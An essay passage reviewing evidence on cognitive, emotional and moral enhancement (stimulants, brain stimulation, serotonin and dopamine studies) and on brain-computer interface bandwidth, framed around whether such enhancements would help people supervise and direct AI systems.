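*Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use*, a 2025 review, reports that stimulants help most when a person's performance is low to begin with. Grover and colleagues found the same pattern with electrical stimulation. The lower someone's score on a general test of cognitive function, the faster their memory improved. Low scorers often improve on a second test anyway, because some of them had a bad day the first time, but the researchers found no relationship between score and improvement in the group given fake stimulation. *Human neuronal excitation/inhibition balance explains and predicts neurostimulation induced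 learning benefits* (2023) also links the benefit of stimulation to the state of a person's brain beforehand.

A popular explanation for the drug results is that dopamine and noradrenaline work best at moderate levels, so a graph of performance against the level of either chemical would look like an upside-down U. On this account, a stimulant helps people who have too little and impairs those who already have about the right amount. Roberts and colleagues suggest that such differences could explain why the average effects are so small, since some people's gains are partly cancelled out by other people's losses.

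Part of the pattern comes from the tests. In the 2016 trial of methylphenidate, many volunteers scored at or near the maximum without the drug, so they had little or no room to improve. The pattern also doesn't always appear. Sambeth and colleagues found that the number of digits a student could hold in mind made no difference to the results, though they had lost this figure for 15 of the 75 students.

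This is bad news for anyone who hopes to solve alignment by making the best researchers better, because those researchers presumably already score near the top. Even if methylphenidate gave them the full average benefit, a person at the 98th percentile would only reach about the 99th. It is less discouraging for people who want many ordinary workers to supervise AI systems carefully, because a treatment that mainly raises the lowest scores could still prevent many mistakes.

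### When one capacity improves at another's expense

The upside-down U also explains why a single dose can help with one task and harm another. Roberts and colleagues note that the best dose of methylphenidate seems to differ between mental abilities. A dose that keeps someone alert through a dull afternoon may be too high or too low for writing a report that evening.

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, volunteers kept going for longer but searched less systematically. A more random approach can help when outcomes are uncertain and people learn by trying things, because it can uncover options they would otherwise have missed. Other researchers have found that methylphenidate and modafinil help slightly with such tasks. In a knapsack problem, all the information is there from the start, so random moves mostly waste time. Research involves both kinds of work. *Enhancement stimulants* quotes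 a reviewer who suspects that stimulants may impair tasks requiring "adaptation, flexibility and planning", which make up much of the work of directing an AI system.

Improving one ability doesn't always impair another. When Grover and colleagues improved one kind of memory, the other didn't get worse. But a trial can detect an impairment only if it tests the affected ability, so a study that tests volunteers only on word lists would miss a decline in planning.

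## Would changing emotion make people more rational?

In the knapsack experiment, stimulants made people try harder but search less well, so some proposals instead target the feelings that interfere with thinking. Fear makes people turn down risks worth taking, and anger makes them hit back before they know who attacked them. Loyalty makes them accept weak arguments from their own side, and they feel little about dangers that are decades away.

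These failings matter more when machines are fast. Suppose an AI system warns an officer of an attack and recommends a response within five minutes. She can't wait until she calms down. If she could turn down her fear for those five minutes, she might notice that the warning depends on a single faulty sensor.

Armed forces are interested in changing emotion. In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamienski lists better emotional control among the benefits that brain devices might bring soldiers. So far, the American projects he describes mostly monitor the brain. The US Air Force has worked with the company Neurable on headphones that track attention, and another company, Aptima, is developing a helmet system that monitors helicopter pilots. Kamienski expects the next stage to add brain stimulation.

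An officer who panics less can better pursue the goals she already has, which makes her more rational. A drug that made her care more about civilians on the other side would change her goals. This is moral enhancement, and it could make her a better person without improving her reasoning.

### Persson and Savulescu's case for moral enhancement

The best-known argument for moral enhancement is in *Unfit for the Future*, a 2012 book by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. They had defended its main steps in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). Humans evolved in small groups where everyone knew everyone else, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Their sense of justice developed mainly for dealings within the group. People now live among millions of strangers and have technology that can affect the whole planet, but their moral feelings have changed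 little.

Persson and Savulescu add that harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if somebody removes almost any card. They expect that as technology spreads, "perhaps millions" of people will become able to destroy life on Earth this century, and they name artificial intelligence as one of the means, alongside biological weapons, nanotechnology and cyberterrorism.

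They doubt that education will be enough, because people often know what is right and fail to do it. They therefore want researchers to look for drugs or genetic methods that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. As evidence that these traits have a biological basis, they point to similarities between identical twins and to research suggesting that women are on average more empathetic than men. They suggest that biomedical methods might make men more like women in empathy and aggression. But showing that a trait has a biological basis does not provide a way to change it, and they admit that finding one may take too long.

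They also think raising intelligence alone could make matters worse in one respect, because it would speed up the invention of weapons. This resembles the worry that smarter people would build AI faster. They still support cognitive enhancement, since scientists may need it to discover moral enhancement in time.

Making the average person kinder would not help much if one malicious person among billions could destroy the world. Moral enhancement would have to reach nearly everyone, including the people least likely to want it. Persson and Savulescu had accepted this in a 2008 paper, arguing that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory.

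Voters would then have to approve the treatment. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, objects that the failings that supposedly make it necessary would also stop people from adopting it. A little evidence supports this. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2011), a philosopher who defends moral enhancement, cites a survey about 19 traits in which respondents were least willing to enhance their empathy and kindness.

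A narrower version would enhance only people with unusual power, such as those who command nuclear weapons or run AI companies, so far fewer people would have to agree to it. But it would help only if the danger came from bad motives. A well-meaning engineer who makes a mistake about alignment could do as much harm as a malicious one, and Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence and negligence are also dangerous.

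### Harris on freedom and useful aversions

The philosopher John Harris supports most kinds of enhancement but not this one. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks people deserve credit for doing good only if they were free to do otherwise, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would also remove virtue.

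Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement leaves people as free as they were, whichever view of free will is correct. If people can be free even though causes fully determine what they do, a drug only changes the causes, and the person acts for the same reasons as anyone who is already good. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a choice, no drug can fully determine it either.

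That is a good answer for a drug that weakens a temptation. Douglas gives the example of a man who keeps cheating on his partners and decides to avoid the bar where the cheating usually starts. The man changes what he feels without correcting any false belief, and hardly anyone would say he has given up his freedom.

The reply is less convincing for the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, concede that it would restrict freedom but think protecting victims justifies this. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, notes that Harris's side must explain why the freedom to do wrong outweighs the value of people behaving well. It is hard to explain why the freedom to murder would outweigh that value.

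In *Better living through chemistry*, Robert Sparrow makes a more political objection. He argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it, and he expects real technologies for shaping behaviour to do more harm than good. This is a stronger reason for caution than Harris's because it doesn't depend on valuing the freedom to commit murder.

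Harris also doubts that, in practice, any treatment could weaken bad aversions without weakening good ones. People ought to feel strong aversion to someone who tortures for pleasure, and a drug that dulled all aversion would dull that too. Persson and Savulescu partly agree. They say that anger may be necessary to make offenders change their ways, provided it is proportionate and aimed at the right person.

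Harris would rather correct the false beliefs that he thinks prejudice usually depends on. Douglas answers with the example of a judge who grew up among racists, no longer believes what they taught him, and knows that his feelings still push him towards harsher sentences for Black defendants. Better information would not help this judge much. Douglas also cites research in which people's automatic racial bias did not correlate with their stereotyped beliefs, and notes that therapists can treat a fear of spiders by gradual exposure, without correcting the patient's beliefs about them.

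The judge's drug may already exist. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* lists propranolol, a common heart medicine, among drugs that can reduce automatic racial bias. But the paper also says that people on propranolol make less utilitarian judgments, giving less weight to the total good an action would do. A judge who took it to become fairer might also change his mind about what punishment is for, which is the imprecision Harris was worried about.

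### Biases that a higher IQ does not remove

Harris expects general improvements in thinking to make people more moral, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people smarter than Einstein would notice when they were rationalising. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent much of his career collecting evidence against these hopes. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many common biases were unrelated to cognitive ability.

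In their clearest example, they told one group of volunteers that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. 78.4 per cent said yes. They told another group the same thing about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and asked whether Germany should ban it. Only 51.4 per cent said yes. This is myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. Volunteers who scored in the top half of the group on intelligence were just as biased as those in the bottom half.

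Intelligence does help on some reasoning tests when people are told to ignore what they know. In one kind of test, people must assume that everything people smoke is good for their health and that people smoke cigarettes, and then say whether it follows that cigarettes are good for their health. It does, although the conclusion is false. More intelligent people seem to be better at setting aside a belief once they realise they should, but no better at realising this.

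Other researchers find a closer connection. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people and found a correlation of 0.54 between rationality and intelligence. If intelligence caused all of that correlation, raising IQ by 15 points would raise rationality by about half a standard deviation. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that the psychologist Timothy Bates found an even closer relationship in 1,570 twins and concluded that a standard test of rationality is really "a great little IQ test".

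The test Bates used includes questions such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. People are careful with a question like that because it looks like a puzzle. The car question doesn't prompt the same care, because each volunteer sees only one version and has no reason to suspect bias. Stanovich makes this point in BPS's *What intelligence tests miss*. Several other biases, including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), are also largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version.

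Neither Burgoyne and colleagues nor Bates tested myside bias, so their results don't contradict Stanovich's main example. But most of his evidence comes from university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population does, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to find. Nobody has tested people with IQs 30 points above the most intelligent volunteers, because no such people exist.

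Stanovich's experiments show that intelligence does not remove the bias, but they do not show that feelings cause it, so they don't establish that people need less emotion. A volunteer could treat the Ford more leniently because she is attached to America or because she has heard more good things about Ford. In the second case, calming her down would not help. Asking her about both cars is also a much cheaper remedy than a drug.

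### Brain-damaged patients who beat healthy people

The best evidence that less emotion can mean better decisions comes from a coin game. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave each player $20 of play money to exchange later for a gift certificate. In each of 20 rounds, a player could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50.

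The sensible policy is to stake the dollar every round, because a staked dollar returns $1.25 on average (half of $2.50), which is 25 cents more than keeping it. Someone who stakes every round can expect to finish with $25. She has about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than $20, which happens if she wins seven or fewer of the 20 tosses.

Shiv and colleagues recruited 15 patients with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion, such as the amygdala, which is important for fear. They compared these patients with 19 healthy people and with seven patients whose brain damage was elsewhere.

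| Group | Rounds staked | After a loss | After a win | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotional circuits | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Healthy | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

All three groups began by betting about as often as they should. The healthy players then grew more cautious, especially after losing. Each coin toss was independent, so a loss gave them no reason to change how often they bet, though they evidently felt that it did.

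The earnings exaggerate the difference. The patients with emotional damage staked about five more rounds than the healthy players, which at 25 cents a round is worth about $1.30. They finished $2.90 ahead, so more than half of their lead was luck. The seven other patients staked slightly more often than the healthy players but earned less, which must also have been luck. The players' choices are therefore better evidence than their winnings, and the difference in choices was large.

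Shiv's colleagues had seen something similar in a patient who drove across a patch of ice. Other drivers had panicked, braked and skidded there, but he remembered that braking was a mistake and calmly steered through.

Winning the coin game doesn't mean that brain damage makes people wise. MindBlog's *The dark side of emotion in decision making* (2011) describes a companion study in which people dependent on drugs also beat healthy players at the game, though few people would trust their financial judgment. Loewenstein told Discover that the stock market rewards risk-taking, which can be disastrous elsewhere. Shiv said that people with this sort of damage typically lose their jobs and their friends (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

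### How the same patients do with cards

All 15 of those patients had done badly on another test, the Iowa gambling task. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues devised it for patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes such patients as having average intelligence and memory but "future myopia", meaning that they make choices in daily life that don't serve their long-term interests.

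A player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks, without being told the gains and losses in each deck. Each card from deck A or B pays $100, and each card from C or D pays $50, but some cards also carry a loss. In every ten cards from A or B, the losses total $1,250, for a net loss of $250. In every ten from C or D, they total $250, for a net gain of $250.

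*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* recounts that healthy players in the original studies gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients kept choosing the bad ones. Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that when a choice turns out badly, the body's reaction becomes attached to that option. When the player later considers that option, she feels a trace of the reaction and chooses something else. A patient who lacks these reactions can understand the game and still not be put off by the bad decks.

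If Damasio is right, reducing emotion would remove something that good judgment needs. But the task has attracted much criticism. Tiago Maia and James McClelland argued in 2004 that players may consciously know which decks are better, in which case the task doesn't show that they need a gut feeling. Bechara's team had asked players open questions about what they knew. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Maia and McClelland thought these questions were too vague, and they used a questionnaire in which players rated each deck and estimated its average result.

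The order of the cards is another problem, because Deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before the ninth card costs $1,250. A player must first learn that the deck is good and then unlearn it. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* points out that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes this kind of unlearning hard, which could explain the patients' results without reference to bodily feelings.

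The task isn't specific to emotional circuits either, since *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* notes that people with injuries in other parts of the brain also do badly on it. Healthy people's results vary too, and Lin, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Reexamining the Validity and Reliability of the Clinical Version*, cite research in which a player's personality and emotional state affected the results.

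*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that Damasio's defenders say other kinds of evidence support the hypothesis. They also say he never claimed that somatic markers had to be unconscious or replace reasoning. That answers Maia and McClelland fairly well, because a player could know which deck is bad and still need a feeling to act on that knowledge. It doesn't answer the point about unlearning.

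Difficulty with unlearning might even explain the patients' results in both games. A person who doesn't change course after a loss will do well in the coin game, where losses carry no information, but badly with the decks, where losses are the only warning. In the coin game, the patients bet almost exactly as often after losing as after winning, which fits this explanation.

Shiv and colleagues similarly distinguish the coin game, where players knew the odds, from the card game, where players had to discover them. The researchers did not know whether the brain handles these two situations differently, but the distinction is useful either way.

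### Serotonin, dopamine and the price of a shock

Brain damage is permanent and affects many abilities at once, so drugs are a better guide to what deliberately changing emotion would do. In an experiment described by MindBlog (2010), the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that raises the activity of the chemical messenger serotonin. They compared its effects with those of a placebo and another drug.

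The volunteers judged moral dilemmas in which they could save several lives by killing an innocent person. On citalopram, they were more likely to say that killing was forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Volunteers on citalopram rejected fewer unfair offers. Both effects were stronger in people who were more empathetic to begin with.

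Hypothetical dilemmas are a poor guide to behaviour, so the team later used real electric shocks. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to make 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The volunteer always got the money, but the shocks went either to the volunteer or to a stranger. The researchers carried out one of the choices at the end.

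The researchers used these choices to calculate how much money volunteers needed to accept each shock. In the citalopram experiment, people on placebo wanted 35p for each shock to themselves and 44p for each shock to a stranger, so they were more protective of the stranger. People on the drug wanted 60p and 73p. They gave the stranger 35 fewer shocks over the whole experiment than people on placebo did. The drug did not change how much the shocks hurt.

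Citalopram raised the price people put on harming themselves by about as much as the price they put on harming others, so it is better described as making people more reluctant to cause any harm than as making them kinder. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* suggests this is because serotonin seems to help people and animals hold back when they expect something bad. When researchers depleted serotonin in rats, the rats stopped responding to punishment.

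In a separate group, Crockett and colleagues tested levodopa, a Parkinson's medicine that the brain turns into dopamine. People who took it no longer protected the stranger more than themselves, and gave the stranger about ten more shocks than people on placebo. This effect was weaker, and the result needs to be replicated. Stimulants raise dopamine by a different route, so they may not have the same effect, but tests of memory and attention alone would not show whether they do.

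Whether citalopram improves anyone depends on the situation. Harris and a colleague, Sarah Chan, called serotonin a "moral de-enhancer". They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner in 2009, would have acted if he had been more averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the other passengers were frightened and didn't think stopping the bomber was wrong. It adds that the early evidence came only from hypothetical cases with innocent victims. The reply is fair in Schuringa's case, but it doesn't help when every option harms somebody innocent. For example, an official who must close a hospital's network to contain a cyberattack needs to be willing to harm a few patients to protect many.

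The ultimatum game is just as ambiguous. In a single round with a stranger, accepting a small share is better than getting nothing. But in repeated dealings, someone who accepts every unfair offer can expect more of them, so the anger that makes people refuse may benefit them.

*Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that electrical and magnetic stimulation are also likely to shift some moral decisions and not others, and are unlikely to improve morality in general.

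### Changing mood by stimulation

Surgeons already change people's moods with electrodes, sometimes unintentionally. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease can alter mood and thinking when doctors tune it poorly, according to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*. Kamienski reports that some patients said they felt "like a machine" or an "electric doll".

Closed-loop devices might avoid some of this. Doctors are trying them for severe depression that has not responded to other treatments. The device stimulates the brain only when it detects a pattern of activity associated with the patient's low mood. Kamienski quotes a psychiatrist who compares this to an electric bicycle that helps when the rider is struggling. He adds that a cyclist can feel the motor, but a patient may not know when the device is acting.

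As with the memory implants tested in people with epilepsy, relieving a patient's illness is not evidence that a healthy officer would judge better with less fear. Focused ultrasound is more likely to be used in healthy people because it could reach the amygdala without surgery, but depending on the settings, it might calm one person and agitate another.

For a healthy user, the harder problem is deciding when the device should act. Doctors and a depressed patient usually agree about which state they want to get rid of. A device that monitored a pilot could be trained to recognize fear from her brain activity, but that activity would not show whether her fear was justified. If the device calmed her every time she was afraid, it would also calm her when the aircraft was in danger.

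Researchers could test whether such a device improved judgment by having the same people play both the coin game and the card game, with real and with fake stimulation. A device that merely made people ignore losses would raise their scores in the coin game and lower them in the card game, which researchers would not detect if they measured only mood.

### Where less feeling helps and where it harms

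Fear of loss hurts people most when they know the odds, the stakes are small and they can repeat the bet many times. An investor who sells after every bad week makes the same mistake as the healthy players in the coin game. Someone with a steady rule for such decisions would gain from less fear, although she could also get much of that benefit by checking her investments less often.

The advantage disappears if a single loss can end the game. Suppose a player of the coin game had to bet everything she owned in each round, losing it all on heads and multiplying it by two and a half on tails. Each round would still return an average of $1.25 for every dollar bet. After 20 rounds, her average wealth would be about 87 times what she started with, but only because of the roughly one-in-a-million chance that she wins every toss. Otherwise, she would have nothing. A fearless player who looked only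 at the average would keep betting. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone believe that AI developers are playing this version of the game, and they would consider a strong fear of losing useful.

Fear also helps when people don't know the odds. A supervisor whose AI system starts behaving in an unfamiliar way is much like a player with four unknown decks. Her unease may be the first sign that something has changed, before she can explain what. Criticisms of the Iowa task make this less certain than Damasio's followers once thought, but his patients' difficulty managing their lives is still a warning against removing emotion altogether.

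Anger helps people resist unfair treatment and condemn cruelty, but it does harm when they don't yet know who is to blame, such as when they must make a quick decision during a cyberattack. Reluctance to harm others protects individuals from people with power over them, but it can paralyse someone who has only bad options. Making either emotion stronger or weaker in every situation would improve some decisions and spoil others.

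Loyalty to one's own side distorts judgment more reliably than any other feeling, and greater intelligence doesn't seem to help. It is also the feeling with the least evidence for a treatment. Propranolol may reduce one kind of automatic bias, but nobody has shown that it makes people fairer when they judge evidence that goes against their own country, company or theory.

Reducing emotion would not make people less short-sighted. The patients with "future myopia" feel less than other people and plan worse. Someone who knows that a danger is serious but can't bring herself to care because it is 20 years away probably needs to feel more. Persson and Savulescu also want to strengthen feelings, so that people care about strangers and future generations. A treatment that does this is much harder to design than one that simply calms people down.

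The officer with five minutes to decide would benefit from less fear if she had trained for false alarms and knew how the sensors fail. She could then follow a rule she already had, as the driver on the ice did. But if the warning was unlike any seen before, she would have no rule to follow, and being calm might only make her quicker to accept the machine's recommendation.

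## How much information can pass between a brain and a machine?

The officer with five minutes to decide would spend nearly all of them reading the warning, checking the sensor and making up her mind. Saying "fire" or "wait" takes about a second, so a faster link from her brain to the machine would save her less than a second. Musk's "bandwidth problem", the main argument for the merge, assumes that people who direct AI, unlike her, usually know what they want well before they can communicate it. Whether he is right depends on how fast existing links are and how fast people can produce anything to send over them, both of which researchers have measured.

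### How researchers score a cursor

Researchers usually test a cursor implant on a grid of squares. One square lights up at random, the user moves the cursor to it and selects it, and then another lights up. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, used what is now the standard score:

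bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares, and a result below zero counts as zero. The logarithm is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one square, so each correct selection scores more on a finer grid. The formula uses N − 1 because one key on a real keyboard has to be the backspace. It subtracts errors because someone who picks a wrong letter needs another correct selection to delete it. With eight squares, log₂ 7 is about 2.8, so one net correct selection a second scores about 2.8 bits per second.

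A 30 by 30 grid has 900 squares, so each selection carries about 9.8 bits. A user who made 75 correct and 6 incorrect selections in a minute would have a net of 69 correct selections, or 1.15 a second, for a score of about 11.3 bits per second.

The current record is about 11 bits per second. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026), a Polish technology report, reports that a Neuralink participant called P15 reached 11.32 bits per second, beating the company's previous best of 10.39. Progress has been fast. In 2017, three paralysed people in a study by Pandarinath and colleagues averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, and the best result before that study was below 1.

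The implants have also become easier to use. The signals that electrodes pick up drift over time, so Neuralink's participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. The company trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of their recordings, which cut recalibration to about ten minutes a week for some participants.

Able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Neuralink figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), so the best implant user is already a little faster than they are. This is a wonderful result for someone who can't move her hands, but it is less encouraging for the merge, because bypassing the hand gained very little speed. Laboratories use different tasks and scoring, which could account for small differences between these numbers but would hardly hide a hundredfold gain.

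The grid task itself may limit users' speed. Users have to notice which square has lit up before they can aim at it, and no implant can remove that delay. Neuralink is testing a cursor that jumps straight to the square the user seems to want, which should at least save the time spent moving the cursor there.

### Converting words into bits

Implants that decode speech look much faster than cursors. Neuralink's speech study reached 75 words a minute, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave a speech implant to a man with ALS, who has used it independently every day for two years. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he also works full time. Typing by thought is slower. The website Live in the Future gives 110 characters a minute, about 22 words, for a 2026 system from the BrainGate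 research group that decodes touch-typing on a standard keyboard layout.

Comparing these with a cursor requires knowing how much information a word carries. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits. Letters in real English carry far less, because the reader can usually guess what comes next. For example, nearly every reader can guess the "er" that follows "the next lett". *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a normal range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter.

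At five characters a word, the speech implant's 75 words a minute is 6.25 characters a second. If each character carries 1 to 1.5 bits, that is about 6 to 9 bits per second, which is less than the record-breaking cursor achieves, even before subtracting errors.

This seems wrong, since nearly everyone would rather speak at 75 words a minute than select letters with a cursor. P15's pace of 1.15 selections a second on a 30 by 30 grid would produce only about 14 words a minute if each selection were a letter. The cursor scores well because its targets are random, but nobody needs to send random squares. A keyboard has fewer and larger targets, so a user could probably type faster, but each selection would carry fewer bits. Bits per second are much better for comparing two cursors than for deciding which device is more useful.

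| Person or animal | Task | Reported result | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink participant P15 | Selecting random squares with a cursor | 11.32 bits per second | 11 |
| Able-bodied people | Selecting targets with a mouse | 8–10 bits per second | 8–10 |
| Neuralink speech study | Speaking through an implant | 75 words a minute | 6 |
| BrainGate typing system | Typing by thought | 22 words a minute | 2 |
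| Skilled typist | Copying text by hand | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Person giving a talk | Speaking aloud | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Paradromics' sheep | Hearing musical tones | 200 or more bits per second | 200 |

(The figures for words assume one bit per character.)

### The sheep that reached 200 bits per second

Investors in brain implants like to quote the last row of the table. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that the company's implant passed 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The company says this rate is 10 to 20 times that of other implants in human trials. Paradromics (2026) gives averages of 201.9 bits per second for one sheep and 230.1 for another, nine to ten months after surgery.

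The researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep while recording from the auditory cortex, which processes sound, and used software to identify the tones from the recordings. They then calculated how much information the software's answers gave about the real sequence. In a demonstration, they encoded each letter of a text as five tones, and the software recovered readable text from the sheep's brain activity.

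This is a fair test of the hardware. It shows that the electrodes still collect a lot of information after most of a year in the brain, and a similar test in people would be expensive. But the sheep wasn't trying to communicate anything. It only had to hear a message the researchers had chosen. A person using the same implant to write would have to decide what to write, which may be much slower.

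### Who the Neuralink trial is for

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink start LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the agency has approved the trial, not the implant. Neuralink has put implants in more than 30 people. It has not announced how many will join LINK or how long the trial will last.

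The trial is for people with paralysis, and the company says people with ALS may be eligible. Even if it succeeds completely, it would provide little evidence about healthy users, whose speech is already about twice as fast as Neuralink's speech implant.

### The estimate of ten bits per second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) think that no implant will make people much faster, because the speed of thought is the limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they collected measurements from nearly a century of research and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the person is doing.

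The simplest case is a typist who copies 120 words a minute. That is ten characters a second, or about 10 bits per second at roughly one bit per character. The estimate excludes how hard she hits the keys and when she blinks, because neither changes the text. If she has to type random letters instead, she slows down sharply. This suggests that her fingers aren't the main limit, since they have the same distance to travel either way.

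A better test separates taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and took slightly longer to solve it. The similar times suggest that hands are not much slower than minds.

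Having to hold the cube in memory may not be the only reason he was slow. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at about 18 bits per second, even though those competitors must remember the order for five minutes instead of a few seconds. A champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed 5 bits per second.

The brain takes in around a hundred million times more information than a person acts on. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single cone, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and that the six million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. Even one neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, carries about 10 bits per second, about as much as a person's entire behaviour. Nobody has explained the gap between what the brain takes in and what a person acts on, and Zheng and Meister suggest the ratio may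 be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

Zheng and Meister call the belief behind Neuralink "the Musk illusion". A person does or thinks one thing at a time, but in the next second it could be any one of about a thousand things (2¹⁰), so it feels as if all thousand were going on at once and only the mouth were too slow to report them. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone.

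### Objections to the estimate

Zheng and Meister answer several common objections to this claim. People with photographic memories would be an exception, but if they existed they would win the memory championships, and the champions are ordinary people who have practiced a lot. The artist who paints whole cities after a helicopter ride took in only about 4 bits per second, if he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air. The feeling of seeing a whole room in sharp detail is misleading, because sight is sharp only near the point a person is looking at.

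A more awkward problem is that the paper's own list of measurements includes rates well above ten bits per second: 39 for speech in 17 languages, 28 to 45 for reading English, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The list also gives only 13 for listening to English, though people presumably don't talk three times faster than anyone can follow. The gap between speaking and listening probably comes from how predictable each calculation assumes language to be. "Ten" is shorthand for something between 5 and 50 bits per second.

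This correction hardly matters for the merge. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk asks his host to imagine communicating 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster than normal. He adds that the other person would need a Neuralink too, or they couldn't absorb it fast enough. Fridman then jokes that nobody listens to his podcast at normal speed. People can follow speech somewhat faster than others produce it, but nobody listens to podcasts at a thousand times normal speed, because the limit is comprehension rather than hearing.

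The objection I would expect Musk to press is that every one of these measurements went through a body.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) broadly sides with Zheng and Meister but concedes that the brain could contain a faster stream of plans and meanings that typing and talking never reveal. Nobody has measured such a stream. Jiang doubts that it runs thousands of times faster, because the brain evolved to control a body. Mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have nearly the same frequencies. One speculative explanation is that muscles contract at similar speeds in all mammals, and the brain has to keep time with them.

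Implants could eventually settle this. If scores level off near those of a good mouse user even as the number of electrodes rises, Zheng and Meister are probably right. There is already a hint of this. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, on the fan site ElonX, reports that Noland Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second 133 days after his surgery, when only 15 per cent of his electrodes were working.

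In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, accepts that people act on no more than about 50 bits per second but still wants implants that record far more. He compares them to a speed camera. A licence plate is only a few characters long, but a camera with eight pixels couldn't read it. Similarly, an implant may need to record a lot of brain activity to extract one slow, simple intention correctly. His company sells such implants, but the argument is sound. It justifies adding electrodes to reduce mistakes, but not to speed up thought.

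### What a faster link would do for someone directing AI

Suppose a manager dictates a 150-word instruction to an AI agent, which takes just under a minute at ordinary speaking speed. The agent works for several hours and sends back a 6,000-word report, which takes her 11 to 18 minutes to read at the rates Zheng and Meister list, and longer if she checks anything. An implant ten times faster than speech would save her about 50 seconds in dictating the instruction.

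Jiang notes that a few words can call up a large amount of shared knowledge, so the listener can fill in what a short instruction leaves out. For example, "Do it like last time" is only five words but may start a week of work. As AI systems gather more information about their users, people should need fewer words to instruct them, which weakens the case for a faster link.

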